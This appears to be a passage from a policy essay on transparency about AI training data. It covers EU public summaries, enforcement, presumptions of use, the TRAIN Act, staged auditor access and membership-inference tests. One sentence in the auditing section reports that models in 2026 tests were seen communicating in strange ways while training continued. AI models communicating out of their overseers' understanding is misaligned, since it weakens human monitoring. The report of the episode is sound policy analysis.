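The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but lack one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. This count is preliminary because a summary for one model may legally cover others built on it, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which models those are.

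OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model went on the EU market, illustrates the grades of C+ and D+. OpenAI names only Common Crawl under large public datasets. When asked whether it has licensed data commercially, it ticks "Other" instead of "yes" or "no" and describes "broad partnerships". The form requires the top 10 per cent of crawled domain names, but OpenAI gives only categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

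The novelist can't do much with this. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, but gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, so she would have to check thirteen years of server logs. The period also begins before OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the entry presumably includes pages that somebody else collected. She does learn that OpenAI uses a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal" when it decides which sites to exclude. The patient will find a "no" beside the question about conversations with the model and a "yes" beside the question about other products, which include ChatGPT. Both answers may be accurate, since nobody could chat with GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had trained it, but a hasty reader will take the "no" to mean that OpenAI didn't train the model on users' conversations.

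Readers who would never sue also get little useful information. An auditor interested in Maltese learns only that the data has "substantial representation across EU official languages", and a biosecurity assessor learns only that OpenAI filtered its data "for quality and safety".

OpenAI is not unusual. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't give the version, and none mentioned a data source that was then the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary has no information on crawled domains.

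Secrecy towards competitors could explain the missing domain names, which would help both competitors and plaintiffs. It explains the failure to name Common Crawl versions less well, because competitors can download every version for free and would gain little from knowing which one a developer used. A publisher, however, could look up its own pages in that version. The omission therefore looks more like caution about lawsuits, though it could also be carelessness.

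The AI Office has not yet shown how much vagueness it will accept. The lab says the office is investigating the summaries, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that copyright featured heavily in the first information requests the office sent to developers in August.

### Enforcement and impact

Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires and what anyone enforces. Their main evidence is the history of American food labels, which regulators no longer check by random sampling. Two agencies with different rules oversee the labels, a third oversees advertising, and together they face hundreds of thousands of claims. Federal law allows competitors to sue, but not consumers. While regulators were investigating its own health claims, the juice maker POM Wonderful won the right to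 sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice.

Competitors are less promising enforcers in AI. A juice maker can buy a rival's juice and test it, but an AI company has no such access to a rival's training data. It may also have used the same pirated collections, which would make it reluctant to have a court examine anyone's training data. Government agencies employ few AI experts. Shen and colleagues want lawmakers to name one responsible agency, fund it properly, and set penalties in proportion to the violation, none of which AB 2013 does.

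Even an accurate, well-enforced disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". American home buyers receive as many as 50 disclosure forms with a federal loan, far too many to absorb, and predatory lending continues. Readers also need an alternative, and a customer who objects to training on copyrighted articles has none if every model that writes news well learned from them. Shen and colleagues would therefore write disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can interpret them for everyone else. The Dublin lab's grades are an early example of such interpretation. Customers can at least see from them that NVIDIA's summaries for its Nemotron models (B and C+) are better than Meta's.

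Companies also adapt to disclosure rules in unintended ways. After American law required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more foods listed it, because a company risks less by declaring sesame that isn't there than by failing to declare sesame that is. This left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects the company whatever the data contains, because the statement can hardly be false.

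### A presumption of use

A legislature could raise the fines for silence, but it could also make silence less useful to developers in court. The presumption of use that the European Parliament proposed in March 2026 would do this by requiring a developer that disclosed too little to prove that it had not used a work. A developer that lost would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs, which might let the novelist afford a lawyer. The EU's intellectual property office, or a similar intermediary, could tell rightsholders when their works were used and check whether developers were complying.

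Some national politicians want a presumption too. On 8 April 2026, the French Senate adopted a bill containing one, after the Council of State gave a favourable opinion, according to Paint and Painting's *Several unions of publishers and authors pursue Meta and its AI*.

Rightsholders have a good argument from fairness. As Kochetkov notes, developers and data intermediaries hold the evidence of use, so it seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on them.

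In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief financed by Meta, Biga (2026) argues against a presumption of use, which he counts among the major barriers to data access, along with a duty to license every item. He thinks countries that build such barriers will lack models that understand their own language and culture. He prefers the EU's opt-out system, and points out that copyright still protects creators against what a finished model produces. That protection doesn't help a novelist if a model learns from her book but never repeats it.

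Developers can also object that they would have to prove a negative. To show that it never used a particular novel, a developer would have to search all its data and convince a court that the search was complete. A developer that had deleted old datasets for privacy reasons couldn't do this. Since every developer would fail to produce the itemised list that Parliament wants, an honest one would have no reason to try harder.

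A narrower presumption would avoid much of this. If a developer left out its list of domains, a court could presume that it had crawled the claimant's website. If it refused to name a private dataset of books, the court could presume that the dataset contained the claimant's book. Each omission would then have its own consequence, which the developer could avoid by disclosing information it is able to provide.

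Proof of use does not always decide a case, however. Like Company would have gained little from a presumption of use, because Szpunar also objected that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The Anthropic case depended on the pirated copies, not on the training itself. A developer with pirated books might prefer to let a court presume that it had used them rather than reveal where it got them. To give that developer a reason to disclose, the court would also have to presume that the source was unlawful.

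A presumption also does not help the auditor or the assessor, because it gives developers a reason to list works but no reason to describe what their filters missed.

### Protection for frank disclosure

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. For example, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly. Neither the EU's AI Act nor AB 2013 offers developers similar protection from copyright claims that arise from what they disclose.

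One option is to reduce what a developer owes for uses it admits. Suppose a developer has 200,000 pirated novels and would pay $3,000 for each if caught, or $600 million in total. A law that charged $1,000 for each voluntarily disclosed novel would bring that down to $200 million. The developer would expect to save money by disclosing only if it thought the chance of being caught was more than one in three. If it put the chance at one in ten, the charge would have to fall below $300 a novel. The discount therefore has to be largest where detection is least likely, which authors would find hard to accept.

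Their objection is stronger than it would be in aviation, where a pilot's harmless mistake usually leaves nobody with a claim. Here the law would give away authors' money to obtain information that partly benefits other people. The European Parliament resists a milder form of forgiveness, insisting that a new licence should not count as redress for past unauthorised use. Developers would answer that an author who never discovers the use gets nothing, and that some payment is better.

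Another version would protect only what a developer tells an approved auditor. A court could not admit that statement as evidence in a copyright case, but the novelist could still seek the same facts from the developer's own records. She would lose nothing she has today, because the developer would not have written the statement without the protection. The engineer could tell the auditor about the pirate library, and the assessor could hear about the gap in the filter.

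This seems the fairer bargain, but once somebody outside the company knows about the pirate library, a lawyer may learn from a rumour which records to ask for. Developers would also be tempted to tell the auditor everything embarrassing so that they could later claim protection for it, and courts would have to distinguish strictly between a statement and the records behind it. The bargain also couldn't work for the public summary, because plaintiffs could read it and a judge couldn't make them forget it.

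### Payment without proof

If developers paid authors whether or not anyone could prove their work was used, plaintiffs would have much less need for evidence. Many European countries already have a similar system for private copying. Buyers pay a small levy on devices and blank media, and collecting societies share the money among authors without determining who copied what.

An AI levy might take 1 per cent of a developer's revenue. On revenue of $10 billion, that would raise $100 million, or $50 a year for each of 2 million eligible books. A novelist would be paid without having to find her book among 12 trillion tokens, and the developer could name its sources with less fear. The collecting society that divides the money would still need to know roughly how much of the data was books, news or pictures, but it could receive those figures in confidence.

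Rightsholders have reasons to dislike the idea. They would lose the power to refuse, and $50 is little compared with the $3,000 that authors of pirated books got from Anthropic. A collecting society could divide the money by sales, which would favour famous writers, or equally, which would pay people whose books no developer had used. The European Parliament wants payment for past use but opposes a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate fee.

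Developers also object to the levy. Where courts accept training as fair use, or the EU's mining exception applies, they would be paying for something the law already lets them do for free. A company like Bria, which has bought licences for all its data, would pay twice unless the levy exempted it.

A voluntary collective licence would meet some of these objections, because authors could stay out and developers could decide whether the price was worth it. British collecting societies are developing one for generative AI. But developers that believe they can train without paying will be reluctant to join, and their sources are the most in doubt.

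Paying copyright holders would leave developers with other reasons not to disclose their training data. A patient who described his illness on a forum could still bring a claim over his health data, so a developer that had copied the forum would rather not name it.

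## Can different people be given different levels of access?

The novelist would be content if the developer told only her that it had used her book, and the biosecurity assessor would much rather nobody else saw the list of hazardous documents the filter missed. Staged access gives recipients different levels of detail under different conditions. In its strictest form, auditor-only access, approved examiners see the data and everyone else sees only the examiners' findings.

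Most of the arrangements that could make up a system with different levels of access already exist, either as working rules or as proposals. They can be ordered roughly from most to least open.

| Who gets access | What they see | Main conditions | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A public summary | None | Anything |
| Rightsholders who ask | Answers about their own works or web addresses | A stated reason, sometimes an oath | Decide whether to sue or ask for a licence |
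| Approved researchers | Data for a particular project | Vetting and data security | Publish results |
| Independent auditors | Data and internal records | Independence and confidentiality | Report findings |
| Regulators | Documentation, and the model if necessary | Legal powers and professional secrecy | Enforce the law |
| Courts and the parties' experts | Whatever matters to the case | A protective order | Fight that lawsuit |

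The levels of access form only a rough ladder, because stricter conditions don't always come with more detail. A regulator may have only a written description of a dataset that an auditor has searched in full.

### Answers on request

The EU only recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains. The Japanese Cabinet Office's August 2026 code, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, is also voluntary, but it specifies in much more detail who can ask and on what terms. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in Japan, wherever they are based. A company that accepts the code publishes an outline of its training data, covering much the same subjects as the EU's form, and keeps its training logs for "a certain period".

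Someone who is suing, or preparing to sue, can ask whether the training data includes a particular web address. They must give their grounds, state their purpose and promise to use the answer only for that purpose. Someone who has made a picture with the AI and then found a similar one online can ask the same question. They must send the picture and the prompt, and promise not to use the answer in litigation. This suits a user who wants to know whether the picture is safe to publish, and the promise presumably stops rightsholders from posing as users.

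The answers are narrow. In the code's example, a creator sends the address of the page that shows her work, and the developer checks whether it crawled that domain or got its content from someone else. According to a footnote, creators generally can't ask whether the works themselves were included. The developer also needs to check only information it can easily access. The novelist would therefore have to find the pirate copy of her book before she could ask about it, and a "yes" would mean only that the developer had used something from that site.

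Companies can decline any of this if they explain why. A well-supported claim that answering is technically impossible counts as an explanation, but simply saying that the company has no procedure yet does not. The Cabinet Office lists the companies that file but doesn't check what they write. 春夏冬 reported after the first day of filings that Google chose not to answer individual queries.

Japan's Cabinet Office summarises the 2,161 comments on the draft in *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026). Some commenters wanted a binding code, or legislation if too many companies ignored a voluntary one. In *AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa makes the related criticism that the companies with the cleanest data will be the most willing to sign up. It is too early to tell, but Google's choice suggests that a company can sign up and still avoid the question rightsholders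 most want to ask.

#### The TRAIN Act

A bill in the US Congress would let copyright owners use a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, instead of a voluntary request. Under the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), a copyright owner would swear that she believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work. The clerk of any federal district court would issue the subpoena if her papers were in order, without a judge weighing the evidence. The developer would have to give her copies of her works from its training material, or records that identify them "with certainty". According to the *TRAIN Act of 2025 One Pager* (2025) from Senator Welch's office, the sponsors modelled the procedure on one for internet piracy.

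To protect other people's information, the bill would let an owner ask only about her own works and bar her from showing what she received to anyone else without permission. If a developer ignored the subpoena, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. This presumption is much narrower than the one the European Parliament wants, because it depends on one unanswered subpoena rather than on a list that nobody can complete.

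California's AB 412 covered mainly registered works, but the TRAIN Act's text has no such limit, so even the patient could perhaps use it as the author of his forum post. But he would have to swear that he wanted the records only to protect his rights as the copyright owner, and those rights may not cover his privacy.

The procedure could be harder to run than California's. The owner would not have to send the developer anything to search for, so BSA could repeat its complaint that a title is not a text. The bill also sets no fee and does not limit the number of requests. Courts could punish bad-faith requests, but that would not deter the many authors who honestly suspect every developer.

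*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that senators introduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025 and two House members did the same in January 2026, with support from the Authors Guild and SAG-AFTRA. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to influence how the courts decide whether training is fair use. The bill would leave that question open, so supporters can argue that it respects the request.

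### Researchers and auditors

Researchers need another kind of permission because they want to study data in which they have no personal stake. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the best working model. It lets approved researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator, not the platform, decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. A platform can object within 15 days that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but must then suggest another way to provide the data.

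The law is about risks that platforms create for society, so the auditor who wants to count Maltese documents can't use it to get access to an AI developer's training data. A similar rule for developers would suit her well, because she has no client who might sue, plans to publish her results, and needs a few thousand documents for a few weeks.

An auditor in the stricter sense also examines what the company did, which requires internal records as well as data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outsiders use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security. It describes four levels of assurance, from short reviews to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) says that American state laws have begun to rely on annual audits by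 outsiders, and argues that a company's review of itself is no substitute for legal accountability. It also says that OpenAI's staff noticed models communicating in strange ways during tests in May 2026 but let the training continue.

These audits mostly concern safety and may not cover the training data. Outside evaluators can usually only send a model questions and read its answers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, says this limits the rigour of their findings and the confidence people can have in them. Someone auditing training data could hardly begin with only that access.

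A simpler option is for an independent examiner to certify the dataset. Matulionyte concludes that certification, like publication, may suit some datasets but doesn't work for others. Bria's licensed pictures would be fairly easy to certify, because there are contracts to check. For the invented developer's 5 million crawled domains, a certifier could confirm that the crawler obeyed robots.txt, but not that every page belonged to the person who posted it.

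### What the AI Office can see

EU law already requires developers to describe the same data at three levels of detail. The public gets a summary. Companies that build products on the model get the data's type and origin and how the developer prepared it, under the European Commission's *Annex 12*. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for a fuller version, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, although some open-source models are exempt.

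Prighter's *Annex XI* gives the legal text for this fuller version, which must include the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how it looks for unsuitable sources and biases. The invented developer tells the public that it used more than 10 trillion tokens, but it would have to tell the AI Office that it used 12 trillion and explain how it chose them. The biosecurity assessor would be especially interested in that explanation, since the public form leaves it out.

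All of this is still description, which is level 1 on Shen and colleagues' scale. An official can't tell from it whether the Maltese text is conversation or translated legislation. The duty also begins only when a developer puts a model on the EU market. Huxiu points out that this leaves room to argue that a model still in research is exempt, however capable it is.

The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, when it sent developers a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found the request more complicated than its title suggested. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal enquiries. It also asked how companies protect their most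 advanced models from theft and how much access they give to outside evaluators. A company that doesn't answer can expect another request and then a fine.

If documents are not enough, the AI Office can examine the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and any access the developer's employees have. It can also order the developer to turn off its logs, so the company can't see what the examiners look at. Training data isn't on the regulation's list, but some employees must have access to it, so the AI Office could probably ask for the same access.

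#### Who may read the case file

Once the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the law, the developer has a right to see the evidence. The file may contain other parties' secrets, such as a rival's account of its own crawler or a publisher's licensing contract. Under the regulation, the developer therefore gets a redacted version, and a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest. They may have to read it at the Commission's premises, and they can't tell their client what they read. If one of them goes to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both the adviser and the developer have to report it.

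When a company claims that information is secret, the Commission can ask it to justify the claim for each document or passage and to provide a short public description of what it wants to withhold. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

In October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for related cases involving AI systems it supervises directly, such as AI features built into the largest platforms. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies would again see the full file only through outside advisers. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

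These rules protect an accused company and the firms whose secrets are in its file, but they don't help the novelist, who is not a party. The documents can be used only in proceedings under the AI Act, so an adviser who saw her book on a list of pirated files could not tell her.

### A room without an internet connection

American plaintiffs can see more than any of these people if their case reaches discovery. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of authors suing it agreed that the authors' lawyers and experts would inspect its training data in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection. They could not bring in phones or cameras, and they could take notes but not copy the data.

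The New York Times and other publishers searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results after they had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the publishers could no longer use the files to trace their articles. The publishers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results on purpose, but the episode shows how much outside searchers depend on the company that provides the machines, even under a court's supervision.

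Litigation is the only level of access that lets someone both inspect the data and use what they find against the developer. It is also by far the most expensive, and a protective order usually confines the evidence to one lawsuit, so the next author to sue has to start again.

### Where the four correspondents belong

The novelist would use the right to ask, and then go to court if she decided to sue. The patient needs to make a similar request, but as a data subject, and European law already entitles him to his own data. The auditor could read her Maltese documents as an approved researcher in a secured room and take away only totals and her own notes. The assessor could work for the regulator, run her collection of hazardous documents through the developer's filter, and publish the score without listing the documents the filter missed.

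Giving different people different levels of access would ease several conflicts. Only one auditor, rather than everyone on the internet, would read the strangers' posts in her sample. The developer could show her its mixing proportions in confidence and still keep them a trade secret. Only a small group would see the hazardous documents.

The patient and the novelist would still disagree about how long the developer should keep its data. Every level of access above the public summary works only while the data exists, so adding levels gives the developer more reasons to keep the patient's post. In Europe, Article 4a of the AI Act would still be an obstacle to giving an outside auditor any labels for religion or ethnicity.

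### Objections to confidential access

#### Findings that can't go to court

An auditor who finds a pirated copy of a novel in the training data has the evidence the novelist needs, but has promised not to tell her. If developers can satisfy the law by opening their data to auditors, rightsholders may end up with less information than they have now.

Supporters of auditor-only access can reply that rightsholders should never have to rely on it to find out whether their work was used. Rightsholders have the right to ask the developer, and the auditor's job is to check that the developer answers honestly. The auditor could, for example, ask about 200 books she knows to be in the data. If the developer denied having 30 of them, she could report a failure rate of 15 per cent without naming a book. The novelist could then cite that figure when asking a judge to order an inspection. This reply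 is good where rightsholders can compel an answer, as under the TRAIN Act, but weak in Japan and the EU, where the developer can decline to give one.

#### Auditors who want to be hired again

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. An AI auditor would face the same temptation to please the client paying it, and would have only a handful of possible clients.

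The usual remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the experts. The AI Office appoints its own experts for model evaluations, and the European Commission has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. A panel of scientists also assists the office. Its members must be independent of developers and are paid for tasks the office requests, according to the rules on EUR-Lex. They can ask the Commission to obtain a developer's documents and share them, with due regard for trade secrets, under *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (Springlex, 2025).

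Twelve months is short enough that an expert could leave a developer's payroll in January and examine its model in February of the next year. A longer gap would prevent more conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude more of the people who know how training data works, many of whom learned it at these companies. For private audits, developers could pay into a common fund that a regulator would use to hire auditors, so that no company could reward a lenient one.

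#### Choosing who qualifies

Somebody has to decide who counts as a researcher, an auditor or a person with a serious claim. If the developer decides, it can turn away its critics. Japan's code comes close to this, because the company judges whether a requester has shown that she is preparing legal action. At the other extreme, a clerk under the TRAIN Act would check only whether the request is in proper form. Under the Digital Services Act a public authority decides, but approved researchers must belong to a research organisation, which excludes freelance journalists and most campaigners.

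Probably no rule can admit every honest critic and keep out every disguised competitor. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would at least make the mistakes visible. The harm from a mistake also depends on the level of access. A developer loses a few minutes if it tells a time-waster whether it crawled one domain, but it can't get the secret back if it shows a rival's consultant the complete data mix. The checks can therefore be light for a single answer and strict for the full data.

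#### A target for thieves

Storing several developers' data in one place for examiners would give rivals and foreign intelligence services a single building to break into. These datasets are smaller than they sound. At about four bytes per token, the hypothetical developer's 12 trillion tokens take up 48 terabytes, which would fit on two or three large hard drives.

The data could instead stay with each developer, and examiners could travel to it, as in the American lawsuits. This avoids a shared store, but the examiner has to work on a computer the developer controls. The Commission's power to switch off logging addresses part of that problem, and keeping a copy of the examiner's results where the developer can't reach it would address the rest.

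Secure rooms protect large items much better than small ones. Nobody can memorise 48 terabytes, but a list of the 100 hazardous documents that a filter missed would fit on a sheet of paper. The assessor may have to destroy the list once the developer has improved the filter.

#### Too few officials

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for AI supervision, which they were due to do by August 2025. National authorities mainly supervise high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself. But governments that are still choosing who will be in charge are unlikely to be ready to carry out detailed audits of training data.

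The amount of work depends on how many models auditors fully examine. The Dublin lab's lists of published and missing summaries have 126 entries in total. If each audit took three people two months, auditing all 126 would occupy 63 people for a year. Auditing one in ten, chosen at random, would take about six people. That seems affordable, and developers would not know in advance which models auditors would choose. But American regulators abandoned the same approach to food labels.

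### Delayed publication

A disclosure regime can also vary access over time. The invented developer's mixing proportions might be worth $10 million to a rival in the month the model comes out, but much less two years later, when everyone has trained newer models on different data. A law could let the developer show the proportions to the regulator immediately and publish them two years later. The same delay would also work for the rules of a filter the developer no longer uses and for the names of small sources that somebody might otherwise try to poison before the next round of training.

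Personal data takes far longer to become harmless. The US government keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, by which time many of the people in them have died. The patient's post would need a similar delay, and no AI company is likely to maintain an archive for that long. Instructions that would help someone make a virus more dangerous may never be safe to release.

Rightsholders would lose most from a delay. An American author normally has three years to sue for infringement, though many courts start that period only when she could have discovered the infringement. Similarly, the European Commission can generally impose a fine only within five years of the conduct, although its investigation can restart that period. If a record became public in the sixth year, it would often be too late for a fine. A law that delays publication would therefore have to extend these limits or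 let rightsholders ask about their own works from the start.

Disclosing earlier would be more useful for safety. The EU's public summary is published when the model is released, but the biosecurity assessor would like to see the list of sources before training begins, while the developer can still easily remove a collection. She could see it in confidence, and the developer could publish a general description later. The AI Act doesn't currently require this early disclosure.

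### The case for telling everyone

Some people think that only public disclosure makes companies accountable. An auditor may miss something, a regulator may be busy or timid, and if their work is confidential, nobody else can tell. David Thiel found abuse images in LAION's collection without needing a certificate or LAION's permission. Because the summaries were on the open web, the Dublin lab could show that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. One commenter on Japan's draft code argued that disclosure is itself "a splendid deterrent" even when the details are modest. A developer that expects strangers to read its list of sources may think harder about what goes on it.

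Giving some people fuller access could also reduce what everyone else gets. Once an auditor can see everything, a developer can argue that the public doesn't need much, and the public summaries are already thin. People without lawyers or a university post would have only those summaries.

However, some details can't safely be published. Publishing the patient's post would expose the patient, and a public list of missed hazardous documents would help people who want to misuse them. For details like these, the alternative to restricted access is no outside access.

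Much of the public's concern is whether the supervision is real, and supervisors can publish a good deal about that without publishing the data. Researchers given access under the Digital Services Act must release their results. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the parties and the main content, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75d*. Auditors could likewise report which models they examined, what they asked for and what the developer refused to show them. They could also check the public summary against the data and report whether it is true, which readers of the summary cannot do themselves.

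## Can a question about training data be answered without showing the data?

Even when only auditors have access, a stranger may read the patient's forum post. Computer scientists have been looking for ways to answer questions about training data without letting anyone outside the company read it. The developer can run a search service, outsiders can test the finished model, both sides can put their confidential information into a sealed computer called a secure enclave, or the developer can supply a cryptographic proof.

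### Searching the data

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data, already runs a search service. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the service compares a model's answer with 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens), highlights passages that occur word for word in the data, and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

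The search is fast because the software has already listed every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list to determine which half the phrase must be in, then repeats this within that half, about 40 times in all. The lists take up 40 terabytes of disk space, so the invented developer would need roughly 100 terabytes for its 12 trillion tokens, which a large company can easily afford.

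OLMoTrace can show whole passages because its data is public, although Liu and colleagues warn that it makes copyrighted text and personal details easier to find. A developer with secret data could use the same index and answer only "yes" or "no", but even those answers would let someone who knows how a post begins recover the rest by guessing one word at a time. With 50,000 words to choose from, a forty-word post would take at most 2 million questions, and far fewer if a program tried likely words first. The developer could refuse searches shorter than 50 words, but then the patient couldn't search for his own forty-word post.

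A "yes" shows that the text is in the index, but believing a "no" still requires trusting the developer. The search also misses edited copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupts the match.

### When is a text "in" the data?

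Because training data may contain edited copies of a text, anyone searching for it must first decide how similar two texts must be to count as the same. Under a common rule, a text is in the data if it shares a run of *n* tokens with any training document. If *n* is small, stock phrases count as matches, but a large *n* misses lightly edited copies.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word after seeing the first half. Then they deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40 per cent of them. When they deleted anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model completed only about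 1 per cent.

The new models could still reproduce the deleted passages because near-copies had remained in the training data or because the passages followed an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with another model, found that many of the memorised passages were licences and other boilerplate. So a model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage from a novel was very probably trained on something close to it, and the novelist may not care whether the copy was exact.

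In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and made hundreds of damaged copies, replacing some tokens at random or scrambling the capital letters. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After further training on these copies, models could often recite the original, and even a very small model could do so when half the tokens were random. A dishonest developer could therefore train on damaged copies of a novel and truthfully say that no passage from the novel was in the data.

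### Guessing from the model's behaviour

Membership inference is a statistical test that looks for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can run it without the developer's help. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that hasn't seen them, so the better tests compare the model with a reference model that wasn't trained on the text. If the first model assigns the text a much higher probability than the second does, the tester concludes that the text was in the first model's training data.

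Even a good test produces many false positives when most of the works it checks were never used. Suppose authors submit 10,000 works, of which the developer used 500. A test that catches 40 per cent of the used works flags 200 of them. If it also wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 9,500, that adds 95 works, so about a third of the 295 flagged works were never used.

Real tests catch far less than 40 per cent. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, 2026) repeated an official training stage of a small OLMo model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They used the original OLMo model as their reference, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents. Nobody testing a commercial model would have such a closely matched reference.

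Applying their results to the 10,000 works gives these figures:

| Test, wrongly flagging 1% of unused works | Used works caught | False hits | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative test | 200 | 95 | 32% |
| Banaei and colleagues, document seen once | 19 | 95 | 83% |
| The same, adjusted for how noisy each document's score is | 44 | 95 | 68% |
| The same without the adjustment, papers seen eight times | 395 | 95 | 19% |

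The last row is a rough estimate because it uses only about 100 pairs, but it suggests that popular texts, which tend to appear in many places, are much easier to detect.

The test with the near-perfect reference correctly picked the used document over an unused one 77 per cent of the time. The best test without a reference managed 57 per cent, when guessing would get 50. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models for one of the strongest known tests, but its equivalent score stayed below 70 per cent in practical settings. Documents used in fine-tuning are easier to detect. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of about 83 per cent for a new test.

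Collections are easier to detect than single documents. Using 13 documents a model had trained on and 13 similar ones it had not, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that it had trained on the collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With a weaker reference that anyone can download, they needed 87 pairs. The unused documents have to be the same kind as the used ones. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers the model had never seen with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

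#### A false-alarm rate that nobody can measure

The 1 per cent in these examples comes from laboratory models whose training data the researchers knew. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish such a rate for a commercial model, because a tester would have to retrain the model without the disputed work and see how it behaved.

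Comparing a work with an unpublished alternative doesn't show whether a model was trained on the work. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data included reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: long passages that the model reproduces, statistical watermarks in the text, and planted random strings. For the third, a publisher could hide a random nine-digit number, one of a billion possibilities, in the web page that carries a novel. If the real number is among the 1,000 to which the model assigns the highest probability, the chance of this happening by luck is at most one in a million. This works only for pages the developer collects after the publisher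 has planted the number. Cleaning software may also remove the number, and a pirate who copies only the novel's text would not copy it.

Anyone who has a text can run a membership test without proving who they are. That matters for the patient, because short posts were the easiest to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for posts from the question-and-answer site, they detected 52 per cent of those used in training, compared with 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. They needed their near-perfect reference to do this, so an employer is unlikely to be able to do it today.

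### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so not even the machine's owner can read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses a key derived from them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and, if the source code is public, rebuild the software to see whether its fingerprint matches. Engineers call this check attestation.

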